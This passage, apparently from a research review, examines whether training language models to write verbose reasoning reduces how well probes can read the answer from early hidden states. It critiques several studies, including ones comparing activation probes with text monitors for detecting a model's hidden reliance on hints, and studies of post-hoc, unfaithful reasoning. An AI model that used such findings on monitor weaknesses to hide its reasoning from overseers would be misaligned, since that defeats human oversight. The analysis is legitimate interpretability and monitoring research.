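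Training on written reasoning may not have caused even the mathematics gain. Math, one of the six models in the comparison, had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical text before the models derived from it were trained on long reasoning. The researchers also used a set of rules to produce the false candidate answers. A model trained on a lot of mathematical text might recognise some of them as implausible without solving the problem.

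Reporting only the largest gain can also hide a loss. If R1Distill had dropped by 5 points while another model rose by 2, the table would show a gain of 2. Zhang and colleagues do report that the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text consistently had higher early probe scores than SimpleRL. All three models write out their reasoning, so this comparison doesn't test verbose against terse training. Still, if imitating long written solutions removed truth information from the early hidden states, one would expect the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text to score lower than SimpleRL.

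#### A probe that can ask the question

The larger difficulty is the method, which Zhang and colleagues call V-probing. An ordinary probe reads a hidden state from the model's normal run without changing the run. V-probing adds a short query to the end of the problem. For a logic grid, the query is the house and a resident's name, set off by new marker tokens. The researchers keep the model's layers frozen and train the markers' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them at the bottom of the network), a small adjustment to the embeddings of ordinary words, and a linear classifier on the final hidden state.

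The probe needs some form of query because a logic grid has many possible questions, and the hidden state at the end of the puzzle contains no information about which house will be tested. But the query passes through every layer of the network, and training can turn its markers into an effective prompt. The method therefore measures whether the frozen layers *can* compute who lives in House 1 when given a well-chosen prompt, not whether they had already done so by the time the model would normally begin to write.

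Suppose that fine-tuning on a verbose teacher's outputs leaves a model able to solve small puzzles internally, but the model stops doing so when it is about to write out its reasoning. An ordinary probe at the last prompt token would find less truth information than before, while V-probing would reactivate the old ability and show little change. The stable V-probing scores are therefore good evidence against a loss of ability, but much weaker evidence against a loss of information in the hidden state the model produces in normal use.

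The control for the probe's own learning mostly holds up. Zhang and colleagues ran the same procedure on a network with random weights, and on the true-or-false tasks it stayed within 4 points of guessing. But on the easy and medium multiple-choice syllogisms it scored 57% and 55%, against 25% for guessing, so the trained parts of the probe must have picked up some regularity on their own. Their description of the untrained network as close to guessing in general is therefore too broad.

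#### A weaker link between early states and final answers

One comparison between models hints at a change in the early states. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that the probe assigned to the right label before the reasoning began. They then checked whether it was higher for questions the model went on to answer correctly. In the instruction-following model, the AUROC was 0.57 on hard syllogisms, 0.55 on hard logic grids and 0.59 on mathematics. In R1Distill, it was 0.53, 0.51 and 0.57.

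On mathematics, the correlation between the probe's probabilities before and after the reasoning was 0.29 for the instruction-following model and 0.05 for R1Distill. On syllogisms it was 0.13 and 0.05, and on logic grids it hardly differed between the models, at 0.30 and 0.29.

These numbers measure how well the early state predicts the later outcome, not how much truth information it contains. A model that reasons well will often reach the right answer whatever it favored at the start, and that alone would make the early state less predictive. The AUROC differences are also only 0.02 to 0.04, and all the values are close to chance.

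### After the reasoning

More reasoning training usually goes with higher probe scores at the end of the written reasoning. On the hard logic grids and on mathematics, Zhang and colleagues found that probes could read the answer better at that point in strong reasoning models than in the other models. To test whether better internal representations explained the difference, they ran a control that kept the instruction-following model's weights fixed and changed the text it read.

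When this model read reasoning written by R1Distill, its probe scores came to resemble R1Distill's more than its own usual scores. The base model also improved when it read solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Text of the same length made up of dots or reasoning about an unrelated problem did not help, and neither did repeating the problem up to five times. So the rise at the pre-answer token comes mainly from the content of the reasoning, which models with quite different training can use. A high score there is therefore weak evidence about what verbose training did to the network.

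On the easy syllogisms, by contrast, probes could read the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning started, but less well as the text grew. The decline was largest in the strong reasoning models. Of all the results for truth values, this one comes closest to showing that written reasoning removes information, although the decline is in the hidden states after the text and the early ones are unaffected. The researchers also cut the text off after 5,120 tokens to save memory. Long chains are the most likely to have lost their conclusions, and strong reasoning models write the longest ones.

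#### Where did the probe read?

Pengmei and colleagues probed their matched terse and verbose transformers on a task called Comparison. The model learns the attributes of 1,000 entities and must then say which of several has the highest or lowest value of one attribute, such as who is tallest among Alice, Bob and Chloe. The terse model outputs just "Bob", while the verbose model first outputs the three heights in order, say 65, 72 and 68.

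Both models learned this task well. With three entities and the largest training set, the terse model was right 91% of the time on entities it had never compared before, and the verbose model was right 96% of the time. A difference between their probes is therefore unlikely to mean that one model failed to learn the task.

Throughout training, the researchers repeatedly fitted linear probes at every layer to predict the winning entity. In the terse model, the probes could not identify the winner from the early layers, improved through the middle layers, and were most accurate near the output. In the verbose model, accuracy was high at every layer. The paper plots these results as surfaces and gives no numbers for them in the text, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

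The interpretation of this result depends on which token was probed. The appendix places the probe at the last token of the question. If that is correct, the verbose model already encoded the winner before it wrote any heights, and training on written reasoning made the answer easier to read at that token. That would be strong evidence against the effect. But the main text attributes the high scores to the written trace in the model's context, and at that token the model has not yet written the trace.

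The explanation in the main text is more plausible. A network that names the tallest person at the end of the question has to look up three heights and compare them, and the very first layers seem unlikely to finish that work. If the heights are already written down, only the comparison remains. In that case, the experiment compares a pre-answer token in the verbose model with the end of the question in the terse one. It confirms that a written solution makes an answer easier to read, but it does not test the earlier hidden state.

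Pengmei and colleagues define a second probe in the same appendix that would have avoided the ambiguity. This fact probe reads the hidden state at an entity's name in the question and predicts that entity's value for the attribute in question. The attribute comes before the names, so at "Bob" the model has already processed the part of the question that asks about height but has not yet written any heights. A terse model must retrieve the heights before it answers, while a verbose model can wait until it writes them. Lower fact-probe scores in the verbose model would therefore support the claim. The paper describes how to train this probe but reports no results from it.

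#### What happens when a hidden state changes

The same study also used causal tracing, which tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. The researchers run the model on the original question and on a corrupted one in which they have replaced a token. They then repeat the original run, but swap in the corrupted hidden state at one position and layer. The effect is

C = log *p*(right answer | original run) − log *p*(right answer | altered run),

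so a large value means that the model depended on the original state.

In the terse models, the important states were in layers 1 to 7, at tokens of the question. In the verbose models, no single state stood out as important on Comparison or on sorting. The verbose models may have relied less on what they had computed while reading the question, or the information may have been spread over several states. The method changes only one state at a time, so the others could make up for the change. On a task that chains two relations together, such as finding the city where Alice's employer is based, the verbose model showed a clear sequence of important states. The terse model never learned that task for new entities, so the two models can't be compared on it.

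Midway through training, Pengmei and colleagues' verbose models often gave the right answer after an incorrect trace, but this gap between answer and trace accuracy closed with more training. This seems to suggest that the models at first have an internal route to the answer and later stop using it. Pengmei and colleagues interpret it as a phase in which the model finds a shortcut to the answer. On Comparison, the gap may instead come from how traces are scored. A trace counts as wrong if any of its values is wrong, but many errors don't affect which value is largest. For example, a model might write 65, 72 and 60 for Alice, Bob and Chloe, with only Chloe's height wrong and Bob still the tallest. The gap cannot show that the model bypassed its own text unless these harmless errors are separated from ones that should have changed the answer.

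### Terse, verbose and latent versions of one model

Ferreira and colleagues come closest to a controlled quantitative comparison. They studied versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that answer directly, write out their reasoning, or reason in latent form. A latent-reasoning model replaces the written steps with a few hidden states that it feeds back into itself as input. The study includes two methods of training such models. CODI trains the model to match a teacher's hidden state at the colon just before the answer, after the teacher has written out its reasoning. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that must reconstruct each written step from the corresponding latent state.

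CODI shows why the choice of token matters so much when training a student on a teacher's activations. It copies from a position where the teacher's whole solution is already in context, so whether the teacher's activations at the last prompt token contain the answer does not directly affect what CODI copies.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the terse version solved 25.5%, CODI 55.5% and the verbose version 61.9%. But on ECQA, a set of commonsense multiple-choice questions, the terse version scored higher than the verbose one, with 68.3% compared to 62.9%.

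#### A label that is close to correctness

The researchers added a sentence to each prompt in which the user suggests an answer, and this answer was always correct. Writing *a* for the correct answer, the label is

*Y* = 1 if the model answers *a* with the hint and something else without it, and *Y* = 0 otherwise.

The probe is given only the run with the hint and has to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it. The original models did not follow hints reliably enough for this. CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned every version to use hints and saved checkpoints during training. By the end, all versions gave the hinted answer at least 93% of the time.

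Once a model follows nearly every hint, *Y* is 1 almost exactly when the model would have been wrong on its own. At those checkpoints, a probe for reliance on the hint is close to a probe for whether the model would have been right on its own, and such a probe does not have to identify the correct answer.

The probe used the hidden states of the answer tokens at all layers and learned how much weight to give each token and layer. The researchers compared it with a language model that they fine-tuned to predict the same label from text. For the terse and verbose versions, this second model read the text those versions had written. For the latent versions, it read words extracted from the latent states with the logit lens, which treats each state as if the model were about to produce a token from it. The following averages come from subtracting the reported changes from the reported scores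 on other datasets, so rounding may shift them by 0.01.

| Version | GSM8K, probe | GSM8K, text monitor | ECQA, probe | ECQA, text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Verbose | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On mathematics, the type of reasoning made almost no difference to the probe. A text monitor reached 0.87 on the terse version, which contains no written reasoning, so much of the signal must be available without the activations. On the commonsense questions, the probe scored 0.13 lower on the verbose version than on the terse one. The difference was almost as large on SIQA, which the probes had not been trained on, with 0.88 for the terse version and 0.76 for the verbose one.

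Probes score substantially lower on a model that learned to write its reasoning than on a terse model built on the same base. One possible explanation is that the terse model has to resolve any conflict between the hint and its own answer as it responds, so the conflict may be visible in its activations at that point. A verbose model may already have resolved the conflict in its text, so that its reasoning and the hint favour the same option by the time it answers. Ferreira and colleagues did not test this explanation, and written text can't be the only thing that lowers the scores, because SIM-CoT writes no reasoning and scored even lower than the verbose model. The averages also cover checkpoints that relied on hints to different degrees.

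#### When the text is the better source

All of those probes read the answer tokens. The researchers also compared probes and text monitors that had access only to the reasoning. On GSM8K, the text monitor mostly beat the probe for the verbose version, but the probe beat the monitor for both latent versions, where the monitor had to rely on the logit lens. On ECQA, probes had some advantage, but scores were generally lower.

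The written arithmetic was so informative because it often contradicted the answer. If a model's steps lead to 50 but it reports the 60 that the user suggested, a reader can see that the answer didn't come from those steps. On GSM8K, the final answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of the cases in which the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. On ECQA's commonsense questions, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% and 7% of cases, respectively. Commonsense reasoning is flexible enough to support whatever the user suggested.

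To check this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant ECQA cases with reasoning from other questions chosen at random. This created artificial mismatches, and the text monitor's average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

The result fits the idea that a model that writes out its reasoning does part of its work in the text, where probing activations may work less well than reading the text itself. It doesn't show that this work was in the activations before training, because the study has no probe scores from before the model learned to reason in writing. It also has no scores for the last prompt token alone.

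### The results by position

In the table, "fell", "held" and "rose" describe the model with more reasoning training relative to the less trained or terse one, except in the first row, where the training was answer-only. No row tests for truth value at the last prompt token in a matched pair of verbose and terse models. The declines occur at or after the written reasoning, and one of them is in a measure of whether the model relied on a hint.

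| Where the probe read | Study and comparison | Label | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an appended conclusion, exact token unspecified | Xie and colleagues: answer-only fine-tuning against none | Whether the conclusion is correct | Rose | From usually below 90% to nearly 100% at the best layers, on the probe's own training examples |
| After the problem and a trained query, before reasoning | Zhang and colleagues, logic tasks: six further-trained models against the base model | Correct answer | Held or rose slightly | Largest gains of 0 to 5 points |
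| After the problem and a trained query, before reasoning | Zhang and colleagues, mathematics: the same models | Correct answer | Rose | Largest gains of 11 and 12 points, possibly from mathematical pretraining |
| After the reasoning | Zhang and colleagues, hard tasks: strong reasoning models against the others | Correct answer | Rose | Mostly due to the content of the text |
| After the reasoning | Zhang and colleagues, easy syllogisms: strong reasoning models against the others | Correct answer | Fell | Larger decline during the reasoning, from a nearly perfect start |
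| End of the question or after the trace, depending on the passage | Pengmei and colleagues: verbose against terse | Winning entity | Rose in early layers | High at every layer, compared with a gradual rise in the terse model |
| Answer tokens | Ferreira and colleagues, GSM8K: verbose against terse | Reliance on a hint | Held | AUROC of 0.91 for both |
| Answer tokens | Ferreira and colleagues, ECQA: verbose against terse | Reliance on a hint | Fell | AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for terse |

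## When the answer becomes readable as a model reasons in text

There is no matched pair of verbose and terse models to compare at the last prompt token, so the next best evidence comes from single models. Several groups have let a trained model reason in text and probed its hidden states along the way. Because the weights stay fixed during such a run, a probe score that rises between the question and the answer gives some evidence of where the model works out the answer, but not of what training changed.

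These experiments suggest that probes usually find the answer early when a question is easy and late when the model needs the written steps, but the exceptions matter to anyone who probes a verbose model.

### Yes-or-no questions before any reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tests five instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. In Anachronisms, the models judge whether a sentence contains something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima. In Social Chemistry, they judge whether an action is acceptable. In Sports Understanding, they judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. In Logical Deduction, they judge whether a statement fits a set of clues, for example about the order of three books on a shelf.

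Each prompt contains four worked examples with reasoning. The researchers built their difference-in-means probe from activations at the colon before the reasoning, to predict the model's eventual answer. They used 500 questions per task to build the probe and another 500 to test it. They also shuffled which option was labeled (A) and which (B), so the probe could not succeed by tracking the letter.

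The table gives the AUROC at the best layer. The number in brackets is the change in the model's accuracy, in percentage points, when it reasons in text instead of answering immediately.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social Chemistry | Sports | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) | 0.688 (−0.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) | 0.878 (+24.2) |
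| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) | 0.707 (+3.4) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) | 0.690 (+10.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) | 0.778 (+10.2) |
| Average | 0.996 (+1.2) | 0.996 (−0.2) | 0.910 (+9.4) | 0.748 (+9.7) |

On anachronisms and social norms, the probe predicts the final answer almost perfectly before the model starts writing. It does much worse on logical deduction. The average probe score tends to be lower on tasks where reasoning helps more, and the researchers conclude that the models work out the logic answers while they write.

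The link between how much reasoning helps and how well the probes perform is weaker than the averages suggest. Reasoning helps about as much on sports as on logic, yet the probes' AUROC is 0.91 on sports and 0.75 on logic. Within logic, the relation even reverses. Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning and has the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the lowest.

The choice of label may explain part of this. The models sampled their text at random, and Gemma 2 2B got only 62% of the logic questions right with or without reasoning. If some of its answers depended on chance in the sampling, they could not have been predicted from the hidden state at the colon. The low score for predicting Gemma's answers could then reflect noise in those answers instead of a late computation.

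The accuracy gain is also a poor measure of how much a model depends on its own text, because to get immediate answers, the researchers also removed the reasoning from the worked examples in the prompt. In another test, they kept the prompt the same, took 50 questions that a model had answered correctly, replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis, and asked for the answer. At most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Qwen2.5 7B changed 6% of its answers on anachronisms, so its 12-point gain there probably came mostly from the worked examples.

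On logical deduction, the two smaller Qwen models changed none of their 50 answers, which is odd if the answers emerge in the text. These models could evidently produce the right answer without writing any steps, yet the probe could barely read it at the colon. Perhaps they work out the answer only at the token where they have to give it, and the word after the colon only starts an explanation. The answer might also be present at the colon in a form that a difference-in-means probe misses. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

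Gemma 2 9B shows the opposite pattern on sports. The probe reached 0.956, but the ellipsis changed 52% of the model's correct answers. A final answer can therefore be readable early and still depend on the text. The state at the colon might encode only roughly whether the sentence is plausible, and the model might need to write down who plays which sport before it can answer reliably.

Models can also revise their early answers. The researchers had GPT-5 slightly alter each model's correct reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer. Given the altered reasoning, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers on anachronisms, the task on which early probes were nearly perfect.

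### Pushing a model along the probe's direction

To test whether the signal influences the answer, the researchers added the probe's direction *w* to the hidden state at one layer for every token *t* that the model wrote:

*h*′*ₜ* = *h*ₜ + *αw*.

A positive *α* pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers pushed models away from answers that had been correct, and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length perpendicular to *w*.

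In every combination, pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers than pushing along random directions. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes disrupted them less. Strong random pushes tended to flip about half of the answers, as expected if a model is just guessing.

The pushes also changed the reasoning. In one sports example, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. In other cases it stated only true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. The researchers take such cases as a sign that the push targets the answer without breaking the model's ability to reason. Their own breakdown makes this less convincing, because GPT-5-mini judged that 108 of 200 sampled cases contained both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. Another 47 had only false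 premises, and 40 had only a conclusion that did not follow.

The push also continued through the final answer, so it may have just made the word "yes" or "no" more likely at the end, as the researchers acknowledge. The results show that the direction affects the answer, but not that the state at the colon had already determined it. Showing that would require a push at that token alone.

The researchers repeated both experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Its early AUROC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms but was much lower than the other models' on the remaining tasks. Steering had almost no effect, even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models use their written reasoning for most of the computation that determines the answer.

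This result is their most direct evidence on verbose training, and it fits the expected pattern. But GPT-OSS 20B also differs from the other five models in its maker, size and architecture. Without a version of the same model that never had the reasoning training, we can't tell which difference lowered the score.

### Sums and counting

A model may not need its written steps to answer commonsense questions. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used small systems of equations that take a known number of steps to solve. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After being shown three worked examples, the model copies the equations, writes B = 5, substitutes it to get A = 1 + 5, and finishes with A = 6. The models solved nearly all of these problems.

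The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each combination of token, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems. They tested the probes on 2,000 other problems that shared no expressions, such as 2 + 3, with the training set, so a probe could not do well by memorising that 2 + 3 goes with 5.

The table shows the best accuracy of any probe on Qwen2.5-7B before the reasoning starts. Guessing one of ten digits at random would give 10%.

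| Value | Operations needed | Best accuracy before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| B in "A = 1 + B, B = 2" | 0 | 100% |
| B in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" | 1 | 50.5% |
| A in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" | 2 | 17.9% |
| A in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2" | 3 | 18.1% |

In the two-step problem, accuracy for A did not pass 90% until the last equation, when the text already contained "A = 1 + 5". Eight other models behaved similarly, with accuracy for A between 17.8% and 26.0% early on and a peak of at least 93% during the reasoning. The peak is taken over a stretch of text in which the model writes the digit itself, so it is less informative than how late the accuracy rises.

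Even the 18% may contain no trace of the calculation. Suppose a probe reads only A's own equation, A = *d* + B, and has no information about B. All values in these problems are single digits, so A can take 10 − *d* values. If every valid pair of *d* and B is equally common, there are 55 pairs, and the best guess is right with probability

Σ (10 − *d*)/55 × 1/(10 − *d*) = 10/55 ≈ 18.2%,

where the sum runs over *d* from 0 to 9. Subtraction gives the same figure. Most of the models' early scores for A are within a point of it. These probes could have got there from the visible digit and the sign alone, with no information about B.

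On the one-step sums, however, the probe scored 50%, so it must be picking up some actual addition. For the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model, the score was 67%. So the models do start calculating while they read, but they usually don't get as far as the final answer. They also seem to neglect values they will not need. When a problem included an irrelevant third variable, no probe identified it more than 44% of the time, even during the reasoning.

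Kudo and colleagues then replaced hidden states with ones from other problems. Replacing states within the written reasoning often changed Qwen2.5-7B's final answer, while replacing states within the problem rarely did. However, they kept the written text fixed, so the model could still read B's value from the text even after the earlier states were replaced. The test therefore shows what the answer depends on once the steps are written, but not whether the earlier states had shaped those steps.

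#### A count that is readable only at the end

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked how readable the final answer was during much longer reasoning on 12 tasks. They studied Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. They read the hidden states with Tele-Lens, a small nonlinear network that transforms a hidden state so that the model's own frozen output layer can turn it into a prediction.

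The clearest case is parity, where the model has to say whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models counted through the sequence in their written reasoning, and did little better than guessing without it. With one digit left to count, Tele-Lens gave the final answer a probability of only 0.51 in both models. Right after the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in the larger one.

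Han and colleagues found a similar pattern on their synthetic puzzles. A nonlinear probe failed to read the answer from the early states here, which makes it less likely that those states contained the answer in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

On this task, Xu and colleagues could predict quite well from the first tokens of reasoning how long the reasoning would be. This doesn't necessarily mean the model had a plan, because longer sequences take longer to count and the prompt already shows how long the sequence is. The predictions were much less reliable on a graph task called Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two points.

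### Recall questions in large reasoning models

Arithmetic and counting tasks are designed to require reasoning steps. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of ordinary exam questions on much larger models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects, and many of its questions need little more than recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. Both sets are multiple choice with four options.

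The researchers tried three ways of predicting each model's final choice from the beginning of its reasoning. They trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give the hidden state at each token so far and predicts the choice from the weighted mixture. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they showed the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option, if any, the first model had settled on.

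On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before Gemini could find a conclusion in the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually as the model wrote.

The researchers compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy improved. A difference near zero means that the answer became readable in the activations and in the text at about the same pace. A large difference means that one improved much faster, in this case the text reader, because the probe was already accurate.

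| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 fits very well with the idea that the answer becomes readable early on easy questions and late on hard ones. GPT-OSS 120B fits less well, since its value on hard questions is still about half its value on easy ones.

The probes were trained only on MMLU questions, which might have made them less accurate on GPQA-Diamond. This is unlikely to explain the contrast, because forced answering showed the same pattern and doesn't need a trained probe.

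How easy a question is, and so how early its answer becomes readable, also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe was generally more accurate early in the reasoning for larger DeepSeek-R1 models. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

#### Where a standard probe finds nothing

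Boppana and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time. These scored near chance across layers and positions. Someone using only these probes would have concluded that the early reasoning contained no answer, even on the recall questions.

The linear probes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* were nearly perfect, but they had a different task. They always read the same token and predicted a meaning, such as "plausible", that many questions share. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* had to work at any point in a long text and predict an option letter, which means something different in every question. The attention probe could also draw on many tokens at once, so its success shows that the answer is somewhere in the early reasoning, but not whether any single hidden state contains it.

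#### Weaker than an immediate answer

Xu and colleagues likewise found early signals on knowledge questions, including commonsense questions and MMLU. But when they switched off Qwen3-32B's thinking mode and made it answer immediately, its answers were more accurate than the best early probe on almost every task.

The model uses the same weights whether it reasons first or answers immediately. If its hidden states at the start of the reasoning contained everything it could work out in a single pass, a good probe there should have been nearly as accurate as the immediate answers. The shortfall suggests that a model computes less of the answer at the outset when it is about to write its reasoning than when it has to answer immediately. The shortfall could also come from an imperfect probe, since Tele-Lens learned each task from at most 4,000 problems, while the model's later layers have had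 far more training in turning hidden states into answers.

The early signal was still useful. When Tele-Lens was very confident within the first five tokens, the researchers stopped the reasoning and had the model answer directly. For Qwen3-32B, this skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and no parity problems. Average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

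### How long a value stays readable

A probe can also read the activations too late. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had Mistral's Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluate nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". The largest had 31 operations, which the model solved one by one in a fixed order. It gave the right final answer to 99.2% of these expressions with reasoning and to 59% without it.

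The researchers measured how clearly the hidden states separated true from false for each operation. A linear probe could fit almost any labels on only 256 expressions, so they estimated *N*\*, roughly the number of randomly chosen dimensions that are enough for a separation, and defined the capacity as

*α* = 2/*N*\*.

A high capacity means that a few dimensions are enough, so the distinction is prominent in the hidden states.

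The capacity for an operation rose just before the model wrote its result and fell soon afterwards. It rose again, less strongly, when the model needed that result for a later operation. Linear probes, however, stayed above 90% accuracy while the model worked through the next two operations, even though the capacity had already dropped almost to its baseline.

Chun and colleagues suggest that the model moves finished results aside to make room for the current step. It can do this because the result is in the text, where the model can look it up at later tokens. The same pattern appeared when the model judged a written description of an applicant against a list of criteria. It also appeared in other models, though less clearly.

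So when a model writes out its reasoning, a probe for an intermediate value may fail just before the final answer even though the model computed the value correctly and used it. The drop in capacity is not evidence that the value was erased, because a trained probe could still read it and the model could bring it back.

#### A truth-value probe with an uncertain baseline

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* is the closest match to the island puzzles because it has the only probe in this group of studies that predicts the correct truth value of a logical conclusion. In its task, PrOntoQA, the model gets rules about invented categories, such as "every wumpus is a zumpus", and has to decide whether a statement about some individual is true. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the final truth value from the hidden states at the end of each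 reasoning step. The probe was 91.7% accurate for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B, and 91.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

This seems to be only weak evidence that the answer is readable throughout the reasoning. The paper does not report how often a probe would be right if it always chose the more common label. Three quite different models scored within 0.1 points of each other, as they would if each probe had learned to always choose that label.

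Every step of a chain also has the same label, so putting states from one chain in both the training and test sets would have inflated the score. Because the score combines all the steps, it cannot show whether the answer was present at the first step or appeared only at the last.

The same probe scores went with very different behaviour, so they did not indicate how much each model relied on its written reasoning. When the researchers corrupted a step and removed the ones after it, DeepSeek-Coder's preference for the right answer fell by 84% on average and Llama's by 21%, while Gemma's grew by 52%.

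### Reading a verbose model too early

These results suggest how a probe would perform on the island puzzles. Suppose a researcher probes a verbose teacher's activations at the last prompt token for whether "Ethan is a knight" is true. With two inhabitants, the probe might do well because the deduction is short. With eight, it would probably score near chance, like the probes for A in the two-step equations. The score should rise steeply if the researcher probes at the end of the written reasoning instead.

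A terse teacher has to reach the answer almost at once, so the difference between the two teachers should depend on the task, though nobody has tested this. On recall questions, both should have a readable answer early. On parity over long sequences, neither should, because a single pass is not enough to compute it. The gap should be widest on problems of intermediate difficulty, which a model can learn to solve in one pass but solves more easily in writing.

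The prediction is less certain for easy questions. In the logic task with the ellipsis, two models hardly needed their written steps, yet probes could barely read their answers at the colon. Qwen3-32B's early signals were weaker than its immediate answers even on knowledge questions. A verbose teacher might therefore score lower than a terse one at the last prompt token, even on problems it could solve without writing anything.

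A low early score would also not be unusual. Most of the models in these studies had no fine-tuning on the task, and their early scores on multi-step problems were still low. The verbose teacher therefore has to be compared with its own base model.

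## Why written steps reduce the pressure to compute the answer internally

Fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states in ways that lower the training loss. If verbose training leaves less of the answer readable at the last prompt token, the simplest explanation is that computing the answer by that point lowers the loss less in verbose training than in terse training. Whether this holds depends on the task and on how the reasoning text is written.

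### What each loss rewards

Let *x* be the prompt, *c* the reasoning and *y* the answer. Terse training minimises

L_terse = −log *p*(*y* | *x*),

and verbose training minimises

L_verbose = −log *p*(*c* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*).

These are Pengmei and colleagues' two objectives with the signs reversed. Suppose *y* is a single token, "true" or "false", and each is correct half the time. A terse model predicts this token from the hidden state at the last prompt token. If that state does not distinguish true from false, the average loss is at least 1 bit. To avoid this loss, the model must compute the answer by that position.

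The first term of the verbose loss splits into one piece per token:

−log *p*(*c* | *x*) = −log *p*(*c*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*c*₂ | *x*, *c*₁) − …

Here, at the last prompt token, the model directly predicts only *c*₁, the first word of the reasoning, which may be the same in every example. The answer comes in the last term of the loss, where the model may only have to copy it from the reasoning *c*.

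A single quantity covers both formats. Let *B* be the total loss that a model saves by having the answer ready at the last prompt token:

*B* = Σᵢ (loss on token *i* without an early answer − loss on token *i* with one),

where the sum runs over every token that the model learns to write. In the terse example *B* is 1 bit. In the verbose format, *B* is close to zero if the written steps make the answer easy to predict and if knowing the answer does not help to predict the steps. The second condition is the weak point of the argument.

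In the island puzzles, *B* measures saved computation, because the puzzle already determines both the program's reasoning and the answer.

### Oliver and Ethan in both formats

The terse model learns to write "Oliver is a knight. Ethan is a knight." The words "Oliver is a" are the same in every puzzle that starts with Oliver, so the first hard prediction is the role that follows them. The model makes this prediction a few tokens after the last prompt token, and by then it must already have ruled out that Oliver is a knave, which takes several steps of deduction.

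Ethan's role is much easier to work out. He claims that Oliver is a knight, so his role is the same as Oliver's, which the model has just written down. Even a short answer can therefore contain a written step, and in an eight-person puzzle the later roles may depend heavily on the earlier ones.

The verbose text begins "Assume Oliver is a knight." If the program always tries "knight" first, the model can predict this sentence without processing either statement. To continue with "His claim holds", it has to compare one assumption with one statement. After it makes a similar comparison for Ethan, both roles are in the text and the model can copy them.

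The difference is clearer in a puzzle where the first assumption fails. Suppose Oliver says, "Oliver is a knave and Ethan is a knight," while Ethan still says that Oliver is a knight. If Oliver were a knight, his statement would make him a knave, so he must be a knave. Since his statement is therefore false, Ethan must be a knave too. A terse model has to write "knave" straight after "Oliver is a". A verbose model still begins with "Assume Oliver is a knight," then derives the contradiction and withdraws the assumption. Knowing early that Oliver is a knave would not help it predict that first sentence.

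### A fixed number of layers

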